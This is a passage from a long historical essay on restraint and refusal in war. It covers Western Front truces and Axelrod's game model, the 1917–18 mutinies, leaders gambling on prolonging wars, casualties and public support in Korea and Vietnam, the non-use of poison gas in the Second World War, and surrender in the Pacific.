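The statistician Andrew Gelman disputes Axelrod's premise that soldiers gained by shooting. In *Methodology as ideology* (2008), he argues that they held fire because it immediately made them safer, since a man who fires reveals his position and may well draw return fire. Marginal Revolution's *No Prisoner's Dilemma on the Western Front* (2005) endorsed an earlier version of the argument and concluded that the fighting was what needed explaining.

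The objection can be expressed in Axelrod's scores. Suppose the danger of shooting takes 3 points off a soldier's score. Shooting at a quiet enemy then earns 2, compared with 3 for holding fire, and shooting at an enemy who is also shooting earns −2, compared with 0 for holding fire. Holding fire is better either way, so the two sides would leave each other alone even if they met only once.

The political scientist Joanne Gowa had already challenged the model in *Anarchy, egoism, and third images* (1986), her review of Axelrod's book. She quotes Ashworth's remark that "aggression and survival were inversely related", since men were more likely to die as more shells passed between the trenches. But this compares shooting by both sides with quiet on both sides, and Axelrod agrees that quiet is better. It doesn't show whether one side could gain by shooting while the other held back, which is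 the point in dispute. Gowa also points to Ashworth's finding that soldiers' behaviour depended on their ties to their own comrades as well as to the enemy. A game between two unified battalions leaves out the ties between comrades.

Writers disagree partly because they treat different people as the player. A battalion may benefit from weakening its opponents before a battle, but the soldier who fires takes the risk himself. A reader of Gelman's blog post *Joanne Gowa scooped me by 22 years* (2010) suggested that a soldier in a single encounter would shoot and go home to fame and money. Gelman replied that the soldier would still have no incentive to risk his life.

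The argument that soldiers had no reason to shoot is persuasive for riflemen, but less so for gunners, who could shell a crowded ration road at little risk to themselves. Infantrymen also worked hard to restrain their own gunners and to punish the other side's breaches of a truce, which would have been unnecessary if nobody had a reason to shoot.

Orders gave soldiers one reason to shoot. In a post for the politics site Good Authority, Gelman notes that commanders had to manipulate the situation to make men shoot. If headquarters took 3 points from anyone who held fire, all four scores would be 3 lower than in the original table, and the dilemma would return. On this view, the commanders helped create the dilemma that Axelrod described, and soldiers could avoid both the punishment and the danger by firing harmlessly.

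Northcott and Alexandrova argue that even if Axelrod had the scores right, the game would add nothing to Ashworth's history, which already explains the truces. Two sides playing tit for tat would never break a truce, but real breaches were common. Retaliation was often threefold instead of equal. The model also leaves out the routines and the sense of obligation that helped truces survive, as Axelrod partly conceded. Nor does it explain why three quarters of the front had no truces.

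That goes a little too far, since the arithmetic does show why long contact mattered. But the trenches are weak evidence for Axelrod's theory. He writes in his memoir that he chose the case from a huge number of possible ones to illustrate the theory, and did not expect it to convince people. His later work also fits the trenches less well. He found that when players sometimes misread each other's moves, tit for tat does better if it lets about one offence in ten go unpunished. Soldiers usually hit back harder instead, and relied on the other side to let the matter drop.

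### The war went on

The truces saved lives in some places, but they did not end the war or prevent its great battles. Men who had spared each other's ration parties attacked when ordered, and millions died. Lafon lists close supervision, social pressure and anger at the enemy among the things that kept fraternisation in check. Anger could grow quickly, because once raids had killed men in a quiet sector, their comrades felt bound to avenge them.

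A truce between two battalions did not change what their governments wanted. Commanders cared about their losses relative to the enemy's, so a truce that spared men on both sides offered them little. When governments showed restraint toward each other, as with poison gas in the Second World War, they had other reasons.

The soldiers could limit the killing only because they valued their lives more than their orders and because their commanders could not watch them closely. They could do this only while it stayed hidden. To stop the attacks, soldiers had to refuse orders openly, as many in the French army did in 1917.

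## Mutiny and war weariness, 1917–1918 and Vietnam

In 1917 and 1918 soldiers in the French, Russian and German armies, three of the largest of the First World War, openly refused to keep fighting. The French army recovered and finished the war on the winning side. The Russian army disintegrated, and the German army was losing men faster than it could replace them when its government signed the armistice.

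### France: a refusal to attack

On 16 April 1917 General Robert Nivelle attacked the German lines along the Chemin des Dames, a ridge north-east of Paris. He had promised a breakthrough within 48 hours, but repeated attacks gained very little ground and caused heavy casualties. The memorial website Chemin des Dames (2017) dates the first collective refusal to 17 April and the last to January 1918. There had been warnings in 1916, when many men of one regiment hid after hearing they were going straight back to the front at Verdun.

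The historian Guy Pedroncini, whose figures History Learning Site reproduces, found mutinies in 68 of the French army's 112 divisions. Seventeen had a single incident, 25 had repeated incidents, and he rated the other 26 as seriously affected or worse. About 35,000 men took part, or roughly 500 per affected division.

Most of the mutineers stayed at or near the front and were willing to defend it. Their main complaint, according to The Independent, was futile attacks, and they also protested against poor food and cancelled leave. Some called for peace, and a few tried to reach Paris. The high command blamed pacifists, socialists and German agents, but almost all the mutineers later fought again.

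The army's courts convicted 3,427 men. They sentenced 554 to death, 1,381 to at least five years in prison or at hard labour, and the rest to lesser punishments. Firing squads shot 49 of the condemned men, fewer than one in ten, according to Welch's *Military Justice*. The army kept the affair so secret that a historian writing in 1920 put the number of executions at 2,700.

General Philippe Pétain had replaced Nivelle in mid-May. In his first directive, which WWI Today dates to 19 May, he assured soldiers that he would not waste their lives and that France would build the tanks, heavy guns and aircraft needed to win. He also made leave more regular and improved the food and rest camps. Until the mutinies were under control, he kept a form of court martial that allowed no appeal outside the army and gave him the final say on executions. For the rest of 1917 the French made only limited attacks,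 with massive artillery support, at Verdun in August and La Malmaison in October.

The mutineers bargained by withholding their consent to one kind of operation, which their commander then largely gave up for the rest of the year. But the line held, and the war continued. The mutiny was also less dangerous to France than it might have been because the Germans learned how serious it was too late to exploit it.

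### Russia: an army that went home

In Russia, disobedience brought down the government first. In March 1917 the authorities in Petrograd, the capital, ordered troops to fire on crowds protesting about bread and the war. Some obeyed, but within a day or two whole regiments had joined the protesters. Tsar Nicholas II abdicated after his senior generals advised him to.

The new Provisional Government wanted to keep fighting alongside Britain and France, but it had to share power with the Petrograd Soviet, a council of workers' and soldiers' delegates. In its Order No. 1, the Soviet told soldiers to elect committees, put those committees in charge of the weapons, and obey the government's military orders only if they did not contradict the Soviet's. The Soviet addressed the order to the Petrograd garrison, but it spread through the army, and officers could no longer be sure they could punish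 soldiers who disobeyed.

For several months most Russian soldiers, rather like the French mutineers, stayed in the trenches but did not want to attack. Then Alexander Kerensky, the war minister, ordered an offensive for 1 July. Some units broke through the Austrian lines, but others held meetings and voted not to advance, and reserves refused to relieve the men in front. A German counter-attack turned the failure into a rout. The government brought back the death penalty at the front, but commanders had few reliable troops to enforce it.

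Most Russian soldiers were peasants, and at home peasants were seizing the landlords' estates. A man who stayed at the front might miss his share. Estimates of desertion in 1917 range from several hundred thousand to about two million. When the Bolsheviks took power in November, they offered peace and land, which the Provisional Government had put off, and signed an armistice in December.

The army's collapse left Russia unable to bargain. In February 1918 the chief Bolshevik negotiator, Leon Trotsky, announced that Russia would neither sign Germany's terms nor go on fighting. German troops resumed their advance and met almost no resistance. Within two weeks the Bolsheviks accepted worse terms at Brest-Litovsk. Russian soldiers could stop their own side's war by leaving, but this did not restrain an enemy whose soldiers still obeyed orders. Their refusal to fight also did not last. The Bolsheviks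 were soon conscripting men for the civil war, and by 1920 the Red Army had about five million on its rolls.

### Germany: surrender, shirking and naval mutiny

Peace in the east allowed Germany to concentrate on an offensive in the west in the spring of 1918. The offensive failed, partly because American forces arrived, as 1914-1918-online notes. By the end of July the German army had suffered nearly a million casualties since March. On 8 August, Allied forces attacking near Amiens captured well over 10,000 men. General Erich Ludendorff, who effectively ran the German war effort, heard that retreating soldiers had called fresh troops moving up to the front "strike-breakers".

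Between mid-July 1918 and the armistice, the Allies took about 385,000 German prisoners. Many other soldiers avoided the front by overstaying their leave, getting lost between railway stations or using slight wounds as an excuse to stay away. Estimates run as high as a million, but nobody could count them accurately. Some historians describe this as a hidden strike. Others stress that whole units surrendered together, often led by their junior officers, because the men were exhausted and could see that the war was lost.

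Germany was running out of the means to fight as well as soldiers willing to do so. More obedient soldiers would have slowed the Allied advance, but Germany was short of men, food and fuel, while about two million Americans had reached France by November. On 29 September Ludendorff told the government that it must ask for an armistice immediately.

The naval mutiny came a month later, so it cannot explain why Germany asked for terms. In late October the admirals planned a last battle against the British fleet without the government's approval. The sailors thought their officers meant to sacrifice them for the navy's honour while peace talks were under way. Crews off Wilhelmshaven refused to sail, and stokers put out the boiler fires. The navy arrested about a thousand men and moved some of the ships to Kiel, where sailors and workers demonstrated for the prisoners' release. By 4 November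 the sailors and workers controlled the city, and within days soldiers' and workers' councils had taken over many other cities.

The revolt made it impossible for Germany to reject the Allies' terms and fight on, as Ludendorff had wanted to do before the Kaiser dismissed him on 26 October. On 9 November army headquarters asked 39 front-line commanders whether their men would follow the Kaiser in putting down the revolution, and only one said yes. The Kaiser left for the Netherlands, and the armistice took effect on 11 November.

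### Why the French army recovered

The French high command could give the mutineers most of what they asked for without losing the war. It could call off attacks that were failing anyway, send men on leave and feed them better. Kerensky could not satisfy his soldiers as easily, because many wanted peace and land, and his government had promised its allies that it would keep fighting and had postponed land reform until after an election.

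French soldiers also had a reason to keep defending their trenches, because the Germans occupied part of northern France. Russian peasants from distant provinces had less reason to care where the front line ran. German soldiers in 1918 were still fighting mostly on French and Belgian soil.

Punishment seems to explain less. Both France and Russia used or restored the death penalty, but it works only if some soldiers are willing to arrest and shoot others. Pétain still had enough soldiers who would do this, and a government that the army accepted, but by July 1917 Russian officers often could not find enough willing soldiers.

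The armies' prospects also differed. The United States had declared war on Germany in April 1917, so Pétain could plausibly tell his men that waiting would help them. German soldiers in the autumn of 1918 had seen their last offensive fail and could expect only a stronger enemy. With just three armies and so many differences between them, it's impossible to say how much each difference mattered, but the cases suggest that refusals are easiest to contain when soldiers object to how a war is being fought and still want to win it.

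### Leaders who can't afford to lose

German leaders were pessimistic long before their soldiers gave up. By the end of 1916 Ludendorff expected to lose a long war, yet Germany fought on for almost two more years. In *War and Punishment* (2000), the political scientist Hein Goemans attributes this to what leaders expect to happen to them after a defeat.

A democratic leader who accepts a moderate defeat will probably lose office but not his life or liberty, while a dictator may be able to stay in power by force. Both could suffer much more after a disastrous defeat, so they have good reason to end a losing war before it gets worse. Mixed regimes exclude much of the population from power but cannot fully repress it, so their leaders may expect revolution, exile or death even after a moderate defeat. Since a disastrous defeat would hardly be worse for them, they may prefer to keep fighting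 for an unlikely victory, a choice Goemans calls gambling for resurrection.

*Risky but Rational* (Goemans and Fey, 2008) turned this into a formal model. Suppose, for example, that the stakes of the war are worth 1, and that Germany's leaders need 0.6 to stay in office while Britain's need 0.5. Both sides expect Germany to get 0.4 if the war continues on its current course. If the German leaders accept that, they lose office. But suppose a risky new strategy has a two-thirds chance of getting them 0.6 and a one-third chance of getting them nothing. Germany still gets 0.4 on average, but its leaders have a two-thirds chance of staying in office.

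The British could prevent this gamble by conceding 0.6, but then they would be left with 0.4 and their leaders would lose their jobs. They do better to let Germany gamble. If the German leaders had needed only 0.45, Britain could have conceded that much and both governments would have survived.

In this model the commitment problem lies between leaders and their own people, who cannot promise to forgive a leader for settling. Neither government is misinformed about the war or afraid that the other will break a treaty. War weariness can make the problem worse. If people expect a bigger reward the more they have sacrificed, heavy losses could raise the German leaders' requirement from 0.45 to 0.6 while their chances of getting that much are falling. The settlement that would have saved both governments would then disappear.

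Goemans and Fey argue that this was roughly Germany's position in the winter of 1916–17. Its ruling elite refused to share power with the growing working class and feared that a peace without gains would bring higher taxes and then revolution. The elite planned to reward the public with land taken from Germany's neighbours and to make Germany's enemies pay for the war. British leaders could offer political reform instead, and in 1918 they more than doubled the electorate.

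In December 1916 the new British prime minister, David Lloyd George, demanded full reparations and "effectual guarantees", which in practice meant the end of Prussian militarism. British leaders knew that Germany would not accept and might respond by letting its submarines sink merchant ships without restriction. The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, had long opposed this as an all-or-nothing gamble, because it would probably bring the United States into the war. When he asked what would happen if the admirals were wrong, they asked what he expected to face by autumn without the submarines. On 9 January 1917 the Kaiser and his advisers decided to go ahead, and the United States declared war in April.

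The case is better evidence of gambling than of rising war aims. Germany wanted more money from Belgium and land for settlers in the east, but Goemans and Fey report that it also dropped its demand for control of the Flemish coast and was willing to restore Belgium on certain conditions. The navy had also promised that Britain would be ready to negotiate before American help could arrive. Leaders who believed this would have had reason to use the submarines even if their own positions were secure. Ludendorff privately doubted that the submarines could bring Britain to its knees, but hoped that a shortage of shipping would make it accept what he called a "sensible peace".

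The theory also holds only if leaders believe that even a moderate defeat would ruin them. In September 1918 Ludendorff found a way to spread the blame by urging that the parliamentary parties join the government and negotiate the armistice. The Kaiser went into exile, but Field Marshal Paul von Hindenburg, the army's commander, was elected president in 1925. Neither general could have counted on this in 1917, but even a disastrous defeat did not ruin everyone responsible for it. Goemans and Fey acknowledge that they chose the case deliberately and that it cannot replace a test on many wars. Weisiger, by contrast, expects defeats to make it harder for leaders to prolong a war for their own benefit.

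### Casualties and public support in Korea and Vietnam

In democracies, voters can turn against a war long before soldiers refuse to fight it. The best-known attempt to measure how quickly this happens is John Mueller's *Trends in Popular Support for the Wars in Korea and Vietnam* (1971). Mueller used polls that mostly asked Americans whether entering the war had been a mistake, and counted "no" as support. He compared the answers with the total number of Americans killed, wounded or missing by the time of each poll.

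He found that support depended on the logarithm of total casualties, so a rise from 100 to 1,000 had the same effect as a rise from 10,000 to 100,000. For Korean War polls worded almost identically to the Vietnam ones, his equation was

support (%) = 117.4 − 15.5 × log₁₀(casualties)

Estimated public support falls from 71% at 1,000 casualties to 55% at 10,000 and 40% at 100,000. *John Mueller's "War, Presidents and Public Opinion"* (Miller, 2007) quotes Mueller's 1973 book, which puts the drop at about 15 points for each tenfold rise in casualties in both the Korean and Vietnam wars.

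The polling data are sparse. *Fighting to win* (Sidman and Norpoth, 2012) notes that Mueller had 25 polls for Korea, covering only 20 of 39 months, and 24 polls for 73 months of Vietnam. Cumulative casualties can also only rise, so they will appear to explain anything else that steadily worsens during a war.

Gartner and Segura, in *War, casualties, and public opinion* (1998), agreed that losses matter but thought Mueller had measured them badly. They reanalysed his data and argued that recent casualties are important in explaining public opinion. A war with 50,000 casualties may look very different to the public depending on whether the monthly toll is rising or falling. In *Conflict Dynamics across Space and Time* (2021), Gartner and Segura also considered where casualties came from. Recent losses and losses from people's own areas predicted opinion better than the logged national total.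 The effect was strongest early in a war, before people had settled on how costly they expected it to be. Althaus (2014) reports that later research tends to favour recent casualties over cumulative ones.

Christopher Gelpi, Peter Feaver and Jason Reifler disagree with both approaches. They think people will accept heavy losses as long as they expect to win, and they tested this on the Iraq War in *Success Matters*. President George W. Bush's approval rating rose during the invasion in 2003 despite American deaths, then fell during the occupation as the insurgency grew. After the United States handed sovereignty back to Iraq in June 2004, deaths continued at much the same rate, but his rating stayed around 50%.

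The political scientist Louis Klarevas criticised these findings in an exchange with Gelpi and Reifler, *Casualties, Polls, and the Iraq War* (2006). He pointed out that a president's overall approval also depends on factors such as petrol prices and hurricanes. In the first half of 2006, most Americans still expected eventual success in Iraq, but about 60% disapproved of Bush's handling of the war. Klarevas also went back to an earlier survey by Feaver and Gelpi that asked how many American deaths would be acceptable to keep Iraq from getting weapons of mass destruction. The average answer was about 30,000, but the median was 500 and the most common answer was 100, so a few very large answers had pulled up the average.

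Sidman and Norpoth reexamined public support for the Korean and Vietnam wars, using more polls and a method designed for data with gaps. In Korea, support fell from 63% in September 1950 to 39% in December, after China entered the war. Based on casualties alone, it would have been expected to fall from 52% to 47%. Once they allowed for the Chinese intervention, the effect of casualties disappeared. In Vietnam, support was the same in November 1967 as three years earlier, despite heavy losses. The Tet Offensive, a wave of Communist attacks across South Vietnam in early 1968, then reduced support by an estimated 14 points. In a Gallup poll that February, about seven in ten of those who thought the United States was making progress supported the war, compared with two in ten of those who thought it was losing ground.

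This is good evidence against a simple link between total casualties and support, but it doesn't settle the dispute. Opponents of a war may say it is going badly because they dislike it. Tet also brought some of the worst American losses of the war, so either recent casualties or the prospect of defeat could explain the change. Even after accounting for Tet, casualties in Vietnam still had a weak effect on support. The two explanations are compatible, since people who can't observe the battlefield may treat rising losses as a sign of failure.

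Public opinion was slow to end the war. Pew Research Center's *Judged Vietnam Had Been a Mistake When U.S. Troop Withdrawals Began* cites Gallup polls in which 26% of Americans called sending troops a mistake in March 1966. The share passed half in August 1968 and reached 60% in January 1973, when the last large withdrawals began. More than 20,000 Americans died in the war after the majority had come to see it as a mistake.

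Some American soldiers had also stopped cooperating by then. Units refused orders to advance, or went on patrols that deliberately avoided the enemy. Soldiers called this "search and evade", and it resembled the tacit truces of the Western Front. President Richard Nixon responded to the pressure at home by cutting the number of American troops in Vietnam from more than half a million in early 1969 to about 24,000 at the end of 1972. He handed the ground war to the South Vietnamese army and relied heavily on bombing. Voters re-elected him by a landslide in November 1972, and the following month he ordered some of the heaviest air raids of the war. The Vietnamese went on fighting each other until 1975.

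## Why poison gas stayed off Europe's battlefields in the Second World War

Governments sometimes hold back one weapon while using almost everything else they have. During the Second World War, the European powers bombed cities and sank merchant ships without warning, but they almost never used poison gas in battle. They had plenty of it, and their soldiers were not refusing to use it, so the restraint came mostly from leaders and generals.

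Few people had expected armies to refrain from using gas. By the end of the First World War, according to von Hippel (2022), a quarter of the artillery shells that both sides fired contained chemical weapons. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the first use of gas, and Britain and Germany promised each other in 1939 to respect it, but both kept preparing for a gas war. By 1945 the two sides had stockpiled half a million tons, five times as much as armies had used in the First World War. American Heritage puts the American stock at 146,000 tons, twice Germany's and twenty times Japan's.

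### Who used gas, and on whom

Italy used gas when it conquered Ethiopia in 1935–36, and Japan used it in China. Germany murdered millions of prisoners, most of them Jews, with hydrogen cyanide and engine exhaust, in camps that needed only small staffs.

| Attacker | Target | Could the target reply with gas? | Did the attacker use gas? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | Ethiopia | No | Yes |
| Japan | China | Hardly | Yes |
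| Germany | Prisoners in its camps | No | Yes, to murder them |
| Germany | Britain and the United States | Yes | No |
| Germany | Soviet Union | Yes | Not on any scale |
| Britain and the United States | Germany | Yes | No |
| United States | Japan | Only weakly | No |

Every large-scale use of gas was against people who could not retaliate with gas. *Churchill and Gas Warfare* (Lewis, 2013) attributes the restraint in battle entirely to mutual deterrence, and says the Nazis gassed the Jews "because their victims could not hit back". This explains why deterrence, which seems to have worked on the battlefield, did not protect the prisoners. It does not adequately explain the murders, since the Nazis had other motives and also killed by shooting and starvation.

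The political scientists Price and Tannenwald offer another reading of the same pattern in *Norms and Deterrence*. They argue that governments had come to see gas as unacceptable in a war between "civilised" nations, but less so elsewhere. Italy, for instance, said that Ethiopia was not worthy of the rank of a civilised nation.

The war between Germany and the Soviet Union helps to distinguish between the two explanations. German leaders regarded the Soviet peoples as inferior and let millions of Soviet prisoners die, so they can hardly have withheld gas out of respect for a fellow civilised nation. But they had reason to fear retaliation, because the Red Army had its own gas and Britain had promised to retaliate on its behalf. The American war against Japan fits the retaliation explanation least well.

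### Threats and plans, 1940–1944

In June 1940, when Britain expected a German invasion, it considered being the first to use gas. Sir John Dill, the head of the army, wanted to use it against troops landing on the beaches. The Herald's *Memo from Winston Churchill to General Ismay* describes the objections. The director of home defence wrote that Britain would lose the moral advantage of keeping its word, and that retaliation would be very serious for an "overcrowded little island". Dill's chief of staff thought that some people would begin to wonder whether it mattered who won. Churchill supported Dill, but the invasion never came. Air Staff's *Plans for Employment of Gas from the Air in Retaliation* (1940) records that by late September his instruction was "We should never begin, but we must be able to reply".

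In May 1942 Churchill announced that if Germany used gas on the Russians, Britain would treat it as an attack on itself and use gas against military targets across Germany. His military chiefs were alarmed because they could not check a Soviet claim that the Germans had used gas. A month later President Franklin Roosevelt made a similar promise on behalf of China, threatening Japan with "retaliation in kind and in full measure" if it kept using gas there (*Statement by President Roosevelt on June 5, 1942*). The United States never carried out this threat, although further reports of Japanese gas attacks followed.

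Roosevelt extended the warning to all the Axis powers in June 1943. In a statement reproduced in Papers Past's *Gas Warfare*, he said that any use of gas would bring immediate retaliation against munitions centres, ports and other military targets throughout the attacker's territory. According to the Evening Post's *German Repudiation* (1943), Berlin radio denied that Germany planned to use gas and accused the Allies of looking for an excuse to use it themselves.

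German chemists working on insecticides had discovered two nerve agents, tabun in 1936 and sarin in 1938, which were far deadlier than the gases of the First World War. The Allies had neither. On 15 May 1943, three weeks before Roosevelt's warning, Hitler discussed gas warfare with Otto Ambros, a chemist at IG Farben who oversaw gas production and reported to him on Germany's stocks. Ambros later described the meeting to the Nuernberg Military Tribunal, which tried him for war crimes.

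Ambros testified that he had told Hitler that countries with more ethylene might be able to make more mustard gas than Germany. Hitler replied that Germany had a monopoly on tabun. Ambros said he had reason to think that tabun was known abroad, because chemists had published work on it in 1902, and that sarin appeared in patents. He warned that if Germany used these gases, other countries could soon copy them and make much larger quantities. He also testified that Hitler did not want to use gas, but that three senior Nazis, Martin Bormann, Joseph Goebbels and Robert Ley, did. The question came up again in August 1944, and Ambros gave the same advice.

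According to HistoryNet's *Merciful Lie?*, the Allies knew nothing about tabun. The chemist Frank Dinan searched the chemical literature from 1896 to 1912 and found no mention of it. Germany had also kept the tabun patent secret, which Ambros should have known as a member of IG Farben's board. Dinan therefore suspects that Ambros lied to Hitler. That is possible, but Ambros was testifying at his own trial and had good reason to present himself as the man who prevented gas warfare.

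Ambros's mistake, or lie, may also have mattered less than it seems. The Allies did not need tabun to retaliate, because they had huge stocks of mustard gas and growing control of the air over Germany. His argument about what they could produce later would have been good even if Hitler had known that they had no nerve agents yet.

Churchill came closest to using gas first in July 1944, when German flying bombs were hitting London and he expected larger rockets to follow. In a minute to his chiefs of staff, he asked for a cold-blooded study of gas attacks that would "drench the cities of the Ruhr". He dismissed moral objections as absurd because everyone had used gas in the First World War, and he compared changing attitudes to weapons with changing skirt lengths. He also argued that Germany had held back only because it feared retaliation, so gas must be to Britain's advantage.

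The chiefs replied on 26 July that, on purely military grounds, starting a gas war would do more harm than good. They did not want bombers to carry gas in place of explosives and incendiaries, which they considered proven. Churchill replied that he was not at all convinced, but that he could not fight the parsons and the warriors at once. The rockets began to hit London in September, and Britain still did not use gas.

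### Accidents that did not start a gas war

On 2 December 1943 German bombers raided the crowded port of Bari in southern Italy. Burning debris set fire to an American ship, the *John Harvey*, which blew up. The ship was carrying 2,000 mustard gas bombs, which the United States had sent to Italy so that it could carry out Roosevelt's promise to retaliate. It had been waiting in the harbour for four days, but so few people knew about the cargo that nobody gave it priority for unloading.

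The mustard gas mixed with the oil on the water and the smoke over the harbour. Hospital staff did not know about the gas and left survivors in their soaked clothes. Military Health System's *Mustard Disaster at Bari* (2015) counts 628 mustard casualties among servicemen and merchant seamen, of whom 69 died within two weeks. Von Hippel gives 617 casualties and 83 deaths. Nobody counted the civilian victims. Churchill insisted on keeping the gas secret because he expected Germany to use the disaster as propaganda. When the news leaked, the Allied chiefs prepared a statement that they would not use gas unless the enemy did first.

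Other incidents ended in the same way. In 1939 Polish troops defending a bridge at Jasło used mustard gas and killed several Germans. The German army correctly assumed that the Polish high command had not ordered it, and General Franz Halder stopped the foreign ministry from using the incident as propaganda. In the summer of 1941 German units reported five Soviet gas attacks. Twelve soldiers had mustard gas wounds, but their commanders decided that at most one gas bomb had fallen. At Anzio in Italy, a German shell hit an Allied store of chemical weapons, and the gas drifted towards the German lines. The Allied commander told his German counterpart that it was an accident, and the German believed him.

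These cases come from *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II* (Legro, 1994), which contrasts them with the air war. When German bombers hit London by mistake in August 1940, Britain responded by bombing Berlin. Both sides had begun the war wanting to limit bombing, submarine attacks on merchant ships and gas, but only the limit on gas lasted.

### Fear, military habit and taboo

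Legro argues that armed forces keep to limits on weapons they dislike and look for reasons to abandon limits on weapons they favour. British officers remembered gas from the First World War as a complication that brought civilian chemists onto the battlefield. Britain's air force had built itself around bombing with explosives, and gave up gas when it threatened to take money from bombers. The German army relied on fast advances, and gas would have slowed its troops and clogged its supply lines. Legro compares seven cases of submarine warfare, bombing and gas, and finds that in all seven the armed force's preferences correctly predict whether it escalated.

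This explains the reaction to Jasło better than fear of retaliation does, since Poland was already losing and could have done little in reply. It also explains why Germany did not use gas while it was winning. But the argument rests on only seven cases, and Legro had to judge the preferences himself. Some of the evidence also points the other way. Dill, a soldier, wanted to use gas in 1940. According to Ambros, the German General Staff asked for more than twice as much of most types of gas as industry supplied, although the army may have wanted it only for retaliation.

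After 1943 the Germans were retreating, and gas could have slowed the Allied advance. The crowded Normandy beaches would have been an obvious target in June 1944. By then the danger of retaliation was a better reason for restraint than the need for a fast advance, because Allied bombers could reach almost any German city. Legro (2000), in *Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II?*, accepts that fear of retaliation, along with shortages of raw materials, significantly influenced at least the German armed forces.

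Fear is a less convincing explanation for the last weeks of the war, when Hitler had little left to lose. Even then, German forces used scarce transport to move their gas away from the advancing Allies, so as not to give them a pretext. Legro cites a suggestion that Hitler may have ordered gas attacks at the end and that his officers did not carry out the order. If so, the use of gas also depended on officers' willingness to obey, but the evidence is thin. There is also little evidence for the popular story that Hitler avoided gas because he had been gassed himself in 1918. Von Hippel accepts it, while *The Nazis Developed Sarin Gas but Hitler Was Afraid to Use It* finds little or no solid support for it.

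Price and Tannenwald think that the other explanations leave out a moral taboo. They point out that fear of retaliation did not stop either side from burning the other's cities, so something must have made gas seem different. In their account, the taboo owed a good deal to luck. In 1899 a conference at The Hague banned shells containing asphyxiating gas before anyone had made one, and the delegates agreed largely because they thought the ban unimportant. After the First World War, chemical companies and gas warfare departments exaggerated the danger of gas to win tariffs and funding. This frightened the public and encouraged new bans, which diplomats could present as confirming an old rule. The stigma then made armies less willing to adopt gas as an ordinary weapon, so it may have contributed to the lack of preparation that other historians cite as a separate cause.

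The best evidence for the taboo is that the United States did not use gas against Japan. The United States had twenty times as much gas as Japan, and it would have been very effective against soldiers in caves and tunnels. After the bloody battle for the island of Tarawa in 1943, two American newspapers ran an editorial arguing that the United States should have used gas there. TIME's *Should the U.S. Use Gas?* reported that the editorial's headline made sensitive readers shudder. But until May 1945 an American gas attack in the Pacific could have set off a gas war in Europe, and Japan could always have used more gas on the Chinese. The case is a clean test of the taboo only for about the last three months of the war, and by then, according to American Heritage, a growing number of American leaders were calling for the use of gas.

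On balance, fear of retaliation explains most of the restraint in Europe from 1942 on, and military habit explains more of it before then. The taboo probably did more to single out gas as the weapon to avoid than to restrain leaders directly. Churchill thought the moral objection was absurd, and the German government was murdering people with gas throughout the period.

### A line both sides could see

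In *The Strategy of Conflict* (first published in 1960), the economist Schelling (1980) explained why the limit was no gas at all. Enemies who can't negotiate have to guess which rule the other side will keep. The two sides could in principle have agreed to use gas only on soldiers, only in defence or only after a warning, and some of these rules might have been fairer. But if some gas is allowed, each side has to decide how much, where and when, and they might answer differently. A rule against all gas needs no explanation, and a breach is easy to recognise. Schelling concluded that tacit limits have to rest on a difference in kind, because a difference of degree gives neither side an obvious place to stop.

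The Geneva Protocol helped by giving both sides a ready-made rule, but Schelling argued in *Arms and Influence* (quoted in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries*, 2026) that the treaty alone could not explain the restraint. Each side could choose whether to comply, and could enforce the rule only by threatening to use gas in return. Like the soldiers who kept truces in the trenches, each government held back on condition that the other did. This required both sides to be able to use gas and to suffer if the other used it, a symmetry that would be missing with an AI adversary that gas could not hurt.

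The line against bombing civilians was less clear than the line against gas, because bombs missed their targets and factories stood among houses, so each raid could go slightly further than the last. This difference could explain why the limits on bombing collapsed while the limit on gas survived, even if the air forces' preferences played no part. Legro's comparison cannot rule out this explanation, because gas had the clearest line and was also the weapon the armed forces liked least. But a clear line was not enough by itself. After Jasło and Bari, either side could have claimed that the other had crossed it, and the limit survived because neither wanted to make that claim.

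### Iraq and Syria

Iraq used gas extensively in its war with Iran in the 1980s and against its own Kurdish population. Iran had little or no gas when the attacks began, and the Kurds had none. Iraq did not admit to using gas until the last year of the war, when it said it supported the general ban but had a right to defend its territory. Although the taboo against gas did not prevent the attacks, Price and Tannenwald take Iraq's delay in admitting them and its justification as a sign that the taboo had grown stronger since the 1920s, when an American senator could openly defend gas as more humane than bayonets and shrapnel.

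Other governments reacted weakly at the time (Duck of Minerva, 2013), but they later agreed on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans making and owning chemical weapons as well as using them. Syria joined in 2013, after its government killed hundreds of people with sarin near Damascus and the United States threatened air strikes. Government forces later used chlorine, and in 2017 sarin again, on towns held by rebels who could not retaliate with chemical weapons.

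## Surrender and refusal to surrender in the Pacific War, 1941–1945

American forces spent much of the Pacific War capturing islands from Japanese garrisons that fought almost to the last man. On 15 August 1945, Emperor Hirohito announced by radio that Japan was giving up, and within weeks several million Japanese soldiers and sailors had laid down their arms. Nearly all of them obeyed when their government surrendered, although very few had been willing or able to surrender individually.

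### Surrender as an exchange

A soldier who surrenders stops fighting, and in return his captor gives quarter, or spares his life. The historian Niall Ferguson analysed both sides of this exchange in a 2004 article. Dollery and Parsons (2007) summarise and criticise his argument in *Niall Ferguson's Political Economy Approach to Prisoner Taking and Prisoner Killing*.

Suppose a soldier thinks he has a 40% chance of surviving if he fights on. If he tries to surrender, he sees a 5% chance that his own side will shoot him, a 10% chance that the enemy will, and a 5% chance that he will die in captivity. His chance of surviving all three dangers is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.95, or 81%, so he surrenders. If he thinks the enemy shoots 70% of the men who try to surrender, his chance falls to 27% and he fights on. Surrender and fighting on give him the same chance of survival when he puts the risk of being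 shot by the enemy at about 56%. His decision depends on his beliefs about the enemy, which may be wrong.

The captor gains information and labour from a prisoner, but the largest benefit may be that other enemy soldiers hear that he is treated well and surrender too. On Iwo Jima, about one American died for every three Japanese defenders. Suppose that an average of 0.03 Americans die for each prisoner taken, because some surrenders are tricks and guards have to leave the front, and that every five prisoners persuade one more man to surrender. At the Iwo Jima rate, each prisoner would then save about 0.07 American lives, more than twice the number lost in taking him. This benefit depends on the captor having lives to lose, so an AI adversary that fought with cheap machines would gain much less by encouraging people to surrender.

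A soldier who accepts a surrender takes the risk himself, but the lives saved may be those of men in another regiment a month later. He may therefore shoot a man his general would want alive. Ferguson called this the captor's dilemma. Dollery and Parsons object that it isn't a prisoner's dilemma, because captor and captive face different choices. They agree, however, that it can similarly lead to more killing of prisoners and a longer war than either army would want. They add that the two sides in the Pacific had little chance to develop customs like those of the trenches, because the Americans usually destroyed a garrison and moved on to another island.

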